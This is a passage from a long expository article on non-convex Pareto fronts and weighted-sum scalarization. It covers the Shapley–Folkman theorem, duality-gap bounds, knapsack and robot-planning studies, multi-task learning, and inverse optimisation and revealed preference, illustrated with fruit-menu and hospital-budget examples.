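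The number of questions rises quickly with the number of objectives. With a tolerance of one tenth of each objective's range, the upper limit is 10² − 9² = 19 questions for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. Each question may require training a new policy. Because learning programs make mistakes, the method repeats part of the search when a new policy contradicts an earlier answer. In experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that make stronger assumptions about the front or the environment.

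## Whether many small decisions restore the prices

Suppose the fruit menu is available on two days. Taking C both times gives 8 apples and 8 pears, while taking A on one day and B on the other gives 10 of each, without the chance involved in a lottery. C is efficient on either day alone, but taking it twice is wasteful if only the totals matter.

The baker turned down the coin flip between A and B because either result would leave her without tarts. She will accept this plan if fruit keeps overnight, since she can store the apples from the first day and bake ten tarts on the second. Over longer periods her best plans are:

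| Days | Best plan | Tarts | Tarts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 14 | 4.67 |
| 4 | A twice, B twice | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | A twice, B twice, C | 24 | 4.8 |
| 101 | A 50 times, B 50 times, C | 504 | 4.99 |

No efficient plan includes C more than once, because replacing two Cs with an A and a B adds two of each fruit. A single C can still be efficient. Over three days, A, B and C together give 14 of each fruit, and no other plan gives at least as much of both. No prices support that total, because a mixture of A and B would give 15 of each. The shortfall is only one of each fruit, and it is no larger over 101 days.

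If the fruit rots overnight, taking A and then B yields no tarts, and the baker should take C every day. A doctor with two patients may be in the same position. Suppose treatment A relieves pain, treatment B restores movement, and treatment C does a little of both. Giving A to one patient and B to the other relieves more pain and restores more movement in total than giving both C, but it leaves one patient unable to move and the other in pain. Repeatedly choosing unsupported options is therefore wasteful only if a gain on one occasion can make up for a loss on another.

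### The Shapley–Folkman theorem

The fruit example illustrates a general theorem about adding up choices from separate menus. If there are many menus and only a few objectives, we can reach any mixture of the possible totals by choosing one option from nearly every menu and mixing options in the rest. The maximum number of menus that need mixing depends only on the number of objectives.

To state this exactly, let *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ be sets of outcomes with *d* objectives, and let their sum be the set of all totals we can get by taking one outcome from each. Then any point *x* in the convex hull of the sum can be written as

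*x* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ,

where each *x*ᵢ is in the convex hull of *S*ᵢ and at most *d* of them lie outside *S*ᵢ itself.

Kerdreux, Colin and d'Aspremont (2017), in *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem*, give a short proof:

1. Write *x* as a sum of mixtures, one from each set. Every option in a mixture has a non-negative weight.
2. The weights satisfy *d* + *n* linear equations. There is one equation for each objective, and one for each set to make its weights add up to 1.
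3. If more than *d* + *n* weights are positive, we can shift them in a direction that keeps all the equations true until one of them reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most *d* + *n* positive weights.
4. Each set needs at least one positive weight, which accounts for *n* of them. At most *d* are left over, so at most *d* sets have more than one. Every other set has a single weight of 1, which is a definite choice.

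Bi and Tang (2016) show in *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* that if *x* lies on the boundary of the hull, at most *d* − 1 sets need a mixture. With apples and pears, *d* is 2, so at most one day needs a mixture. To get 15 of each fruit over three days, the baker would need A, B and an even mixture of the two. The mixture is not for sale, so she takes C in its place.

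To see why the average dent shrinks, we can replace each remaining mixture with a real option from the same menu. If every menu fits inside a ball of radius *L*, each replacement moves the total by at most 2*L*, and all of them together move it by at most 2*dL*. This limit doesn't grow with the number of menus *n*, so the error per menu is at most 2*dL*/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

A better choice of replacements reduces the total error to at most *L*√*d*, the bound that Starr gives in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem*. Dey and Xu obtain bounds of this kind by picking each replacement at random, with the mixture's weights as probabilities. The errors are independent, so the square of the total error averages at most *dL*², and at least one selection has a squared error no larger than that average. For the fruit menu, *L* is about 7.07 and the bound is 10, so the error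 per day is at most 10/*n*.

The farm with increasing returns has a much deeper dent than the fruit menu, since dividing its land equally cuts the total harvest from 10 tons to 5. With several such farms, an efficient plan never divides the land of more than one, so ten farms produce at least 95 tons under any efficient plan, compared with 100 if they all specialise. Kerdreux and colleagues illustrate the theorem with shapes bounded by the same square-root curve, and the average of ten such shapes is nearly convex.

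L. S. Shapley and J. H. Folkman worked out the theorem in private correspondence, and Starr published it in 1969 to study markets in which people dislike mixtures. Suppose each person owns 5 apples and 5 pears and ranks baskets by the larger of the two amounts. At equal prices, each person wants to trade for 10 apples or 10 pears. At any other prices, everyone wants the cheaper fruit. If there is only one person, no prices make her content with what she has, but a hundred people can trade at equal prices until 50 have only apples and 50 have only pears. With 101 people, one person is left with 5 of each and nobody to trade with. Starr used the theorem to show that large markets have approximate equilibria of this kind, in which the number of dissatisfied people is at most the number of goods.

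### Hospitals that share a budget

Robert had $10 million for three all-or-nothing options: P ($6 million for 60 lives), and Q and R ($5 million for 45 lives each). His best plan saved 90 lives, while the upper bound calculated from prices was 96 lives.

Suppose five such hospitals pool their $50 million. They can fund all five Ps for $30 million and spend the other $20 million on four of the ten Qs and Rs. This saves 300 + 180 = 480 lives, or 96 per hospital, whereas five separate hospitals would save 450. For example, four hospitals could get P and Q, and the fifth only P. The lottery with these same proportions would also have saved 96 lives on average, but it would sometimes have exceeded Robert's budget, while the pool achieves that average with certainty and always stays within its budget.

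A single price of 9 lives per million dollars now explains every decision, as it did for Robert alone when he had $11 million.

Pooling does not help steadily as hospitals join:

| Hospitals | Budget | Most lives saved | Bound from prices | Gap | Gap per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 90 | 96 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | $20 million | 180 | 192 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | $30 million | 270 | 288 | 18 | 6 |
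| 4 | $40 million | 375 | 384 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 5 | $50 million | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| 103 | $1,030 million | 9,870 | 9,888 | 18 | 0.17 |

Two or three hospitals gain nothing by pooling. As more join, the total gap cycles indefinitely through 0, 6, 12, 18 and 9 lives. Because it never exceeds 18, the gap per hospital approaches zero.

This also limits how often an efficient plan can depart from the price. At 9 lives per million, each omitted P lowers the pool's score by 6 lives, and each unspent million lowers it by 9. These losses add up to the gap, so an efficient plan omits at most three Ps, whether the pool contains three hospitals or three thousand. One of the best plans for three hospitals omits every P, so an observer who saw only those hospitals might conclude that they had no price per life. Three omissions would be hard to find among three thousand hospitals.

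### How large the gap can be

Optimisers have turned the theorem into bounds that apply before anyone solves the problem. The problem must be separable, meaning that its total cost is a sum of costs from *n* separate parts, linked only by *m* shared constraints such as a budget. For each part, let *ρ* be the depth of its dent, measured as the greatest height of its cost curve above the highest convex curve that nowhere exceeds it. Aubin and Ekeland proved in 1976 that the duality gap is at most

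(*m* + 1) × (the largest *ρ*).

The number of parts does not appear in this formula. If the parts are of similar size, the total cost grows with *n* while the bound stays the same.

Udell and Boyd (2018), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, reduce the bound to the sum of the *m* largest values of *ρ*. They also count fewer constraints towards *m*. A constraint that affects only one part doesn't count, because it can be treated as a restriction on that part's options. Inequality constraints count only up to the largest number that can hold with equality at the same time.

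To apply these bounds to the hospitals, suppose they can spend part of an option's cost but save nobody until they have paid all of it. Just below $6 million, P saves no lives, while the straight line from no funding to full funding is almost at 60. P's dent is therefore 60 lives deep, and the dents for Q and R are 45 deep. With one shared budget, Aubin and Ekeland's bound is 120 lives and Udell and Boyd's is 60, for any number of hospitals. The true gap is at most 18 lives, well below both bounds.

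One of Udell and Boyd's examples shows that nobody can improve their bound for all problems. In it, ten tasks each cost $1 unless they receive a full unit of a resource, and only 0.99 units are available. No task can get a full unit, so the total cost is $10, while the lower bound from prices is $9.01. The gap is 99 cents, just under the $1 depth of each dent.

Bi and Tang improve the bound for parts with many options. Step 3 of the proof limits the total number of positive weights, so if several parts need mixtures, most of those mixtures can contain only two or three options. These often leave a shallower dent than mixtures of many options. In one example, each user of a network must send all traffic along a single path, and a mixture of *k* paths creates a dent of at most (*k* − 1)/*k* times the largest link capacity. When there are at least as many users as links and each user has many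 paths, the new bound is about half the old one. If users instead value traffic logarithmically, the improvement grows with the size of the network. With 100 links, the bound falls from at least 461 to about 69. The bound does not improve when the parts are identical and each has a single variable, because mixtures of two options already produce the deepest dent.

### Finding a plan close to the bound

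A small gap means that a good plan exists, but the right prices may not be enough to find it. Suppose the ten tasks share 9.5 units of the resource. Giving each task 0.95 units is optimal in the convex version of the problem, where partly supplied tasks get partial credit, but it completes none of them. Giving nine tasks a full unit each and the tenth the remaining half unit is equally good in the convex version and completes nine.

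Udell and Boyd avoid the useless solutions by minimising a random linear function over the convex problem's solution set. With probability one, the result is a corner of that set, where the bound holds. Optimising over the whole set can be difficult.

Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont (2024), in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman*, need only the best bound from prices. Their method has three stages:

1. Announce prices, let each part choose its own best option at those prices, and add the result to a running average. Adjust the prices according to how far the average still misses the bound and the constraints, and repeat. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and after *K* rounds the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√*K*.
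2. Remove surplus weights from the average, as in step 3 of the proof, until at most *m* + 1 parts still have a mixture.
3. Replace each remaining mixture with something the part can actually do.

If the parts are divisible, the last stage uses the average itself, and the method achieves Aubin and Ekeland's bound up to the error from the first stage. The solution may also violate the constraints by that error.

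Indivisible parts need a different measure, because *ρ* is infinite when a part cannot carry out the mixture. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont instead use the difference between such a part's highest and lowest cost. They prove a similar bound when every mixture has a real substitute that uses no more of any shared resource. Power plants satisfy this condition because an operator can run a plant at its minimum output when a mixture would run it below that level, and the extra electricity still helps to meet demand. When no such substitute exists, the method tightens the constraints in advance to leave room for the replacements, which weakens the bound.

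### When the total gap disappears too

In the bounds so far, the gap per decision approaches zero but the total gap may not. Dey and Xu prove that the total also approaches zero if the sets are smooth in the right places. The condition is that for each extreme point of a set's convex hull, the set itself contains a ball of some fixed radius *r* that touches the point. The rest of the set can have any shape. If *β* limits the size of each set's dents, the total dent of *n* such sets with *d* objectives is at most

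√((*n* − *d*)²*r*² + *dβ*²) − (*n* − *d*)*r*.

With two objectives and *r* and *β* both equal to 1, this is about 0.1 for 12 sets and 0.01 for 102 sets. The older bound is about 1.4 in both cases.

Suppose, for example, that each battery in a group costs (*x*² − 1)² to run at rate *x*, so that charging or discharging at a rate of 1 is free and standing idle costs 1. The rates must add up to zero. If the number of batteries is even, half can charge and half discharge at a rate of 1, at no cost. If the number is odd, one battery could stand idle at a cost of 1, but it is cheaper for all of them to adjust their rates slightly. With *n* batteries, each adjusts by about 1/*n* at a cost of about 4/*n*², so the total cost is about 4/*n*. This total is about 0.35 for 11 batteries and 0.04 for 101.

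The hospitals can't make small adjustments of this kind, because they must fund each option in full or not at all. Dey and Xu note that the total dent does not vanish for sets of yes-or-no choices. Their condition also fails for the farms with increasing returns, although each farm can vary its harvest continuously. Near a single-fruit harvest, the attainable set narrows to a sharp point that leaves no room for a ball, and the worst total shortfall stays at 5 tons for any number of farms. Limits on an individual part's choices can also create sharp corners, so the result does not directly cover problems with such limits.

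### When pooling does not help

A bounded gap is reassuring only if it is small compared with the total. Suppose the five hospitals could also fund a programme that costs $60 million and saves 900 lives. It is their best buy, at about $67,000 per life, but they have only $50 million, so they still save 480 lives while the bound from prices rises to 750. Fifty hospitals with $500 million could fund the programme, all 50 Ps and 28 of the Qs and Rs. This would use the whole budget and leave no gap.

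The theorem also requires separate decisions. Suppose the option chosen on the first day, A, B or C, must be repeated every day afterwards, as a railway must keep its original track gauge on each new line. After *n* days the possible totals are (10*n*, 0), (0, 10*n*) and (4*n*, 4*n*). This is the original menu multiplied by *n*, so the dent grows in proportion to the totals and the possible daily averages stay the same.

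Each additional shared constraint weakens the bounds because it allows one more part to have a mixture. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont point out that an electricity grid usually has far more plants than time periods in which it must meet demand. But if an operator schedules 100 plants for every hour of a week, there are 168 demand constraints, so the theorem allows a mixture at every plant. Kerdreux and colleagues consider Aubin and Ekeland's bound highly conservative and show that tolerating small violations of the constraints can reduce the number of mixtures.

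The same difficulty arises if apples do not keep. An apple today and an apple tomorrow are different goods, so each extra day adds two objectives as well as one menu. The number of exceptions the theorem allows then grows faster than the number of days, so the theorem does not limit how often the baker may take C. The doctor's case is similar, because each patient's pain relief is a separate objective.

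Even when only the totals matter, someone has to be able to move money between hospitals. In the plan that saves 480 lives, four hospitals save 105 each and the fifth saves 60. The fifth could have saved 90 with its own $10 million, so its administrator has a reason to stay out of the pool unless the others can compensate the hospital.

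## How often frontiers are non-convex in practice

On the fruit menu, weighted sums miss one of the three efficient outcomes. If someone uses weights to choose for the baker, she gets ten pieces of one fruit and loses the four tarts she could have made from C. A trader who values apples and pears equally loses nothing, because she prefers A or B to C. The number of efficient outcomes missed is therefore a poor guide to the value lost, which also depends on what the person wants.

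### Knapsacks, assignments and networks

When options are combinations of indivisible items, most efficient outcomes are usually unsupported. In *The small world of efficient solutions*, Gomes da Silva, Clímaco and Almeida Filho (2009) studied knapsack problems, where we choose items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. They generated 30 problems with 100 items each. Every item had a weight and two values, all drawn at random between 1 and 100, and the knapsack could hold half the items' total weight.

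| Efficient solutions per problem | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 18.5 | 25 |
| Unsupported | 57 | 106.4 | 156 |
| All | 73 | 124.9 | 177 |

Weighted-sum scalarization misses about 85% of the efficient solutions in this case. Könen and Stiglmayr call such a majority typical of combinatorial problems, citing 1998 work by Visée and colleagues.

The dents in these fronts are shallow, however. If we could pack fractions of items, the best packing for any required total of one value would split at most two items. Leaving both out lowers each total value by less than 200, since no item is worth more than 100 on either value. An efficient packing therefore can't fall short of a mixture by 200 or more in both values at once. Even a random selection that fills the knapsack is worth about 2,500 on each value, so the shortfall is below 8%. As with the pooled hospitals,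 the limit of 200 stays the same however many items there are.

A shallow dent doesn't guarantee that a supported outcome is close by, because the mixture is not an option. In *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, Sayın (2024) tested this on knapsack problems and on assignment problems, which match workers to jobs. Unsupported outcomes outnumbered supported ones, but the supported ones almost always represented the whole front well.

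A weighted-sum search can miss efficient outcomes even when they are supported. Suppose each of 100 lorries either pays a toll or takes a slow road that adds an hour to its journey. The 101 efficient outcomes range from 100 tolls and no extra hours to no tolls and 100 extra hours. They all lie on a straight line, so they are all supported, but a program that tries different weights may find only the two corners at the ends. In *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, Könen and Stiglmayr (2026) found that as link capacity grows in networks that carry goods, the corners alone represent the front badly, while the full set of supported outcomes covers nearly as much hypervolume as the whole front.

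Some combinatorial problems have frontiers with no non-convex regions. Suppose a planner must connect several towns by cable and wants a low total cost and few overhead sections. Starting from the cheapest network, she can reach each further efficient outcome by swapping one overhead section for a buried one, and each swap adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. *Biobjective Optimization Problems on Matroids with Binary Costs* (2021) proves that every efficient solution is supported in a class of problems that includes this one.

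### The worst case

*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2021) bounds the loss from considering only supported solutions. With two positive objectives to minimise, for any feasible solution there is a supported solution that is no higher on one objective and at most twice as high on the other.

To prove this, we weight each cost by 1 divided by its value in the target solution, so the target's weighted sum is 2. The solution with the lowest weighted sum scores at most 2, so neither of its costs can be more than twice the target's, and they can't both be higher than the target's. With n costs, the limit is n times the target's. Bazgan and colleagues give examples that come arbitrarily close to these limits.

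There is no such limit when the objectives are benefits. Suppose the options are (100, 0.5), (0.5, 100) and (50, 50). A mixture of the first two gives 50.25 of each good, so the third option is unsupported. Someone who uses weights gets 0.5 of one good when she could have had 50. If we replace 100 with a larger number and 50 with half that number, the loss grows without limit.

This difference between costs and benefits depends partly on how we describe the options. C has four pears and A has none, so the ratio is infinite. But if we count how far each option falls short of ten of each fruit, A's shortfalls are 0 and 10 and C's are 6 and 6, so A's shortfall in pears is less than twice C's. Knowing that an option is "at most twice as bad" may therefore be little help to someone who needs a minimum amount of each good.

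### Training one network on several tasks

When one neural network learns several tasks, each task has its own loss, a measure of error. The standard method is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Specialised optimisers instead treat the losses as separate objectives and are meant to help when the tasks conflict. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a heated dispute about whether these optimisers are any better than weighted sums. In 2022 both Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues found that, with well-chosen training settings, weighted sums matched or even beat them.

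Hu and colleagues mathematically analyzed linear models in which all tasks share features computed from the input, and each task's prediction is its own combination of those features. If there are at least as many features as tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time. The front is then a single point, and minimizing the weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it. The same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough.

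With fewer features than tasks, the tasks compete. Suppose three tasks share one feature, and the best possible predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.25. We can measure success by how much of each task's predictable variation the model captures:

| Shared feature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for task 1 | 100% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Best for task 2 | 6.25% | 100% | 6.25% |
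| Best for task 3 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 100% |
| Balanced | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Like C on the fruit menu, the balanced feature is efficient, but no weights select it, because the first three rows average 37.5% for every task. Equal weights leave at least one task at 21% or less. With three shared features instead of one, the model would capture 100% of all three tasks, leaving no trade-off.

Hu and colleagues show that when *k* tasks share one feature, the attainable outcomes form 2^(*k*−1) curved surfaces. A balanced outcome can lie in a valley where several surfaces meet, and no choice of weights can reach it. The whole front lies on one surface exactly when we can reverse the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks have a negative correlation. Reversing a sign is harmless because a task can multiply the feature by a negative number. Two tasks always satisfy this condition.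 The three tasks in the example don't, because reversing one task changes the signs of two correlations and leaves the third negative.

On a real dataset, Hu and colleagues found that specialised optimisers could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums could not. They also propose randomising as a remedy. In the example, picking one of the three specialised features at random would capture 37.5% of each task on average.

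Network width explains part of the disagreement. A wide enough network has no trade-off for a specialised optimiser to handle better, but in a narrow one such an optimiser may find outcomes that no weights select. The single-point result applies only to losses on the training data, however. Tasks can still compete on new data, so how we combine the losses can matter even in a wide network.

### Robot paths

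A robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths runs into the pillar. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024) explain that having several ways around obstacles makes closeness to them a non-convex objective, which makes the Pareto front non-convex.

Wilde and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a weighted Chebyshev score, using 200 random sets of weights for each problem. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 2,000 random sets of weights in a cluttered indoor space. Each cell in the table gives the weighted-sum result first and the Chebyshev result second. The first four rows are from Wilde and colleagues and the last two from Kalavadia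 and colleagues.

| Problem | Distinct solutions found | Coverage | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing two obstacles | 9 / 17 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.15 |
| Driving near another car | 22 / 29 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.28 |
| Route, total closeness to obstacles | 11 / 40 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.19 |
| Route, closest approach to obstacles | 6 / 10 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Indoor route, two objectives | 15 / 69 | 0.68 / 0.77 | not given |
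| Indoor route, three objectives | 37 / 74 | 0.77 / 0.79 | not given |

Coverage is the hypervolume when every objective runs from 0 to 1. The largest gap is the distance from the most isolated point on the front to the nearest solution found.

In the two-objective indoor test, the weighted sum found less than a quarter as many solutions as the Chebyshev score but had 88% of its coverage. Many of the missed paths are small variations on each other, so they add little coverage. Kalavadia and colleagues' faster approximate method found only 52 solutions, but its coverage was also 0.77.

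But coverage doesn't always reveal serious omissions. In the same test, the weighted sum found no path that goes between the obstacles, so someone who wants that compromise would have to accept a different kind of route. The largest gap measures this loss better. In the driving problem, the two methods have almost the same coverage, but the weighted sum's largest gap is nearly twice as wide.

Kalavadia and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from using a weighted sum. Suppose the user wants to minimise the largest weighted cost, but the robot minimises the weighted sum with the same weights. The largest weighted cost can't exceed the sum, and the sum is at most the number of objectives times the largest, so with two objectives the robot's largest weighted cost is at most twice the lowest possible. Other weights may do better, but finding the best ones is NP-hard.

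Engineers have a practical reason to accept some loss from using a weighted sum. On a graph of possible routes, standard algorithms minimise a weighted sum quickly, whereas minimising the Chebyshev score is NP-hard. Kalavadia and colleagues planned movements for a robot arm with seven joints in a simulated kitchen. The exact method took 1,048 seconds on average, while their approximate method took 2.7 seconds, with an average error of about 1%.

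The approximate method relies on the fact that a path with no supporting weights may consist of stretches that each have them. Suppose a robot crosses two rooms. In the first, a 5-second detour avoids 10 units of risk, and in the second, a 2-second detour avoids 3 units. If the robot has only 2 seconds to spare, it should take only the detour in the second room, even though the one in the first avoids more risk per second. Skipping the detour in the first room is optimal only if one second of time is worth at least 2 units of risk, while taking the detour in the second is optimal only if it is worth at most 1.5. The path is therefore not optimal under any single exchange rate between time and risk, although each room's part of it is optimal under some rate.

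The method repeatedly removes a stretch of the current path and reconnects the ends by minimising a weighted sum with new weights. It keeps the best complete path it has found. Kalavadia and colleagues can't guarantee that every graph has suitable stretches, but they found them common in practice.

### Fronts made for testing

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* gives figures for a concave front with two objectives to be minimized. At each end of the front, one objective is 0 and the other is 1, while at the balanced design both are about 0.56. For someone who wants to minimize the larger objective, either end is 78% worse than the balanced design, which is not far from the theoretical limit of 100%. For someone who wants to minimize the sum, the balanced design is 12% worse than either end, so a method that misses the middle of the front misses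 nothing useful to them.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* also tests a convex front, where 52 of the 99 weights still select one of the two ends. Getting mostly designs at the ends therefore does not prove that a front is non-convex.

Non-linear scores do not always solve the problem. One of the methods in the comparison uses fuzzy logic, which treats descriptions such as "tolerable" as matters of degree. The user names a reference design, and costs near that design's costs count as tolerable. The method selects designs all along the non-convex front if its rule rates a design as desirable when both costs are tolerable, but it always selects the same end of the front if the rule rates such a design as only tolerable.

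*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 19 test problems in which a program runs a simulated city. At each step the program can add or remove one unit of production, which uses up resources such as water, food and labour. The user states how much each objective matters, and a single trained policy has to adapt to any such preferences. Some of the fronts are smooth and convex, while others have dents or separate pieces. Jiang and colleagues train their own baseline with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev score so that it can reach outcomes in the dents.

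Jiang and colleagues also argue that hypervolume is not enough to judge such a policy, because it can be high when the policy does well on some requests but often fails on others. They therefore also measure the proportion of the policy's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes, and how consistently the outcomes follow the user's stated preferences.

The test designers chose the shapes of the fronts, so we can't use these tests to estimate how common non-convex fronts are elsewhere. The uplift payments in electricity markets are better evidence that non-convexity has real costs.

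### Specialists and generalists

Evolution also has to deal with trade-offs. In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins plotted the possible forms of an organism by their fitness in two environments and called the result a fitness set. Suppose a species could take three forms, with these numbers of surviving offspring per adult:

| Form | Wet conditions | Dry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wet specialist | 3 | 0.2 |
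| Dry specialist | 0.2 | 3 |
| Generalist | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The generalist lies in a dent in the front, because an equal mixture of the specialists averages 1.6 in each condition. If every animal meets wet and dry conditions equally often during its life, and fitness is the average of the two columns, natural selection favours the specialists, which average 1.6, over the generalist, which averages 1.4.

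The result changes if whole years are either wet or dry, since population growth then multiplies from year to year. Over one wet and one dry year, a population of only one kind of specialist shrinks to 0.6 times its original size, while a population of generalists grows to 1.96 times. A lineage whose offspring are always half wet specialists and half dry specialists grows by a factor of 1.6 every year, or 2.56 over the two years, so the generalist wins only if no lineage can produce such a mixture. If the generalist had 1.8 offspring in both conditions, the front would have no dent and the generalist would do best in every case.

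In 2013 Maharjan, Nilsson and colleagues tested Levins's idea on the bacterium *E. coli* in *The form of a trade-off determines the response to competition*. They engineered strains that divide their resources between survival and multiplication in different fixed proportions, measured the trade-off curve in several environments, and found that its shape depended on the environment. A model based on the measured shapes predicted how the mix of strains would change under competition, and experiments confirmed the predictions.

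## What observed choices reveal about a utility function

If someone takes A from the fruit menu, we can infer only that an apple is worth at least one pear to her, and only if we assume she has a fixed exchange rate. Inverse optimisation studies inferences of this kind. An observer knows the menu and the choice, and looks for an objective function under which that choice is the best available.

### One choice from one menu

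If we replace C with (6, 6), it has the highest weighted sum whenever an apple is worth between two thirds of a pear and one and a half pears. Someone who takes it could have any rate in that range. Watching her take it every day for a year doesn't narrow the range, because every rate that fits the first choice also fits the rest. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove that this is normal for menus with flat sides and sharp corners. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best option is almost certainly a single corner, and a range of weights fits it. They therefore estimate the choice and report the full range instead of picking one set of weights.

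Choices from different menus narrow the range. If she takes (7, 5) over (6, 6), an apple is worth at least one pear, and if she refuses (10, 1) for (6, 6), it is worth at most one and a quarter. On a smooth front that bulges outwards, a single choice can narrow the range to one value. On the quarter disc, for example, (6, 8) is the best outcome only if an apple is worth exactly three quarters of a pear. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) describes recovering a decision maker's weights from a single Pareto optimal solution in this way.

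All of this assumes that she has fixed weights. If she takes A, she may care only about apples, or she may rank baskets by the larger of the two amounts. Her choice is as consistent with either ranking as with any exchange rate.

### Fitting weights to C

No weights make C the best option on the original menu, so an observer who insists on weights has to settle for the closest fit. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) introduced a popular measure of fit called the suboptimality loss. It is the highest score on the menu minus the score of the option the person took:

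| Weight on apples | Highest score | Score of C | Loss | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A or B |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | A |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | A |

Equal weights fit best, with a loss of 1. But an observer who uses them will predict that the chooser takes A or B next time, and will be wrong whenever the chooser takes C. More data won't help, because equal weights still fit best after a thousand choices of C, and the average loss is still 1.

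Another approach measures how far the predicted option is from the observed one. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) does this for factory planners. It assumes they minimise a weighted sum of costs, with some decisions restricted to whole numbers, and looks for weights whose best plan is close to what the planners did. It also adds a term that favours simple models. On the fruit menu, A and B are both about 7.2 from C, so without that term every set of weights fits equally badly and the observer learns nothing about the weights.

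An observer who wrongly assumes that the person could have chosen any mixture of A and B will find that (5, 5) beats C, and will conclude that the person chose C carelessly. Classical inverse optimisation also has trouble with choices like C. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) shows that the standard problem has no solution when the observed point is in the interior of the feasible set, however close it is to the boundary.

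Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, offers a way to separate some mistakes from dents. Kitaoka looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the observed one in every objective, rather than weights that make the observed option itself best. If someone takes (4, 4) from a menu that also has (6, 6), equal weights select (6, 6), which has more of both fruits, so the new loss is zero, while the ordinary loss would be 2. On the original menu, only C has at least as much of both fruits as C, so the new loss can't fall below 1. A positive minimum for a single choice therefore means that no supported outcome matches or beats it in every objective, so the choice can't be treated as waste and corrected with weights.

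### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) treats this as a case of inverse optimisation, because the task is to find the cost function that the agent would be minimising if its behaviour were optimal. Researchers often simplify the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as treasure collected and time taken, which then serve as the objectives.

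If a submarine in Deep Sea Treasure always heads for the treasure worth 24, and there is no discounting, the weight with the smallest suboptimality loss is the one at which the two ends of the front tie. The loss there is about 7.5, and an imitator trained on that reward would fetch the treasure worth 1 or the one worth 124 instead of the one worth 24.

Random policies create a different difficulty. In the orchards, where the agent can pick apples or walk away to pick pears, always picking apples shows that an apple is worth at least 0.9 pears. Walking with probability 1/11 each day shows that an apple is worth exactly 0.9 pears. But every policy is optimal at that rate, so even an observer who knows the weights exactly can't predict the probability of walking.

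Adding features can make a weighted sum fit the observed choice. If the observer of the fruit menu also counts tarts, C becomes (4, 4, 4), while A and B have no tarts, and a positive weight on tarts alone selects C. But a feature that fits is easy to find. The smallest-ratio score from an earlier section fits any efficient choice with positive amounts of every good, so a feature needs some support from outside the data, such as knowing that the person is a baker.

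### Several menus

We can test whether someone has a utility function by checking whether a single ranking explains her choices from different menus. Suppose she takes C from {A, B, C} and then A from {A, C}. The first choice ranks C above A and the second ranks A above C, so no ranking without ties fits both. If she takes C both times, any ranking with C on top fits.

| Choice from {A, B, C} | Choice from {A, C} | Choice from {B, C} | Strict ranking | Fixed exchange rate |
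|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | A, B, C | an apple is worth 1 to 1.5 pears |
| A | A | C | A, C, B | an apple is worth at least 1.5 pears |
| C | C | C | C first | none |
| C | A | C | none | none |

The last two columns are separate tests. The chooser in the third row has a consistent ranking but no fixed exchange rate. The two pairwise choices in that row alone rule out a fixed rate, since no rate makes C at least as good as both A and B.

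Consistency tests don't depend on the shape of the menu. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a survey, gives a general version that Richter proved in 1966. Say that *x* is revealed at least as good as *y* if the person found *x* acceptable on a menu that included *y*, and revealed better if she also rejected *y* there. Her choices come from some complete and transitive ranking exactly when no chain of these comparisons that includes a "better" leads from an option back to itself. The menus can be any sets, but the observer has to know every option the person would accept from each menu, not just the one she took.

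### Shopping at market prices

Economists usually see only purchases. If a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded *y*, *x* is revealed at least as good as *y*. If *y* was cheaper, *x* is revealed strictly better, because she could have bought *y* and had money left for more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one.

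Here is a shopper who breaks it, with $10 to spend each week:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
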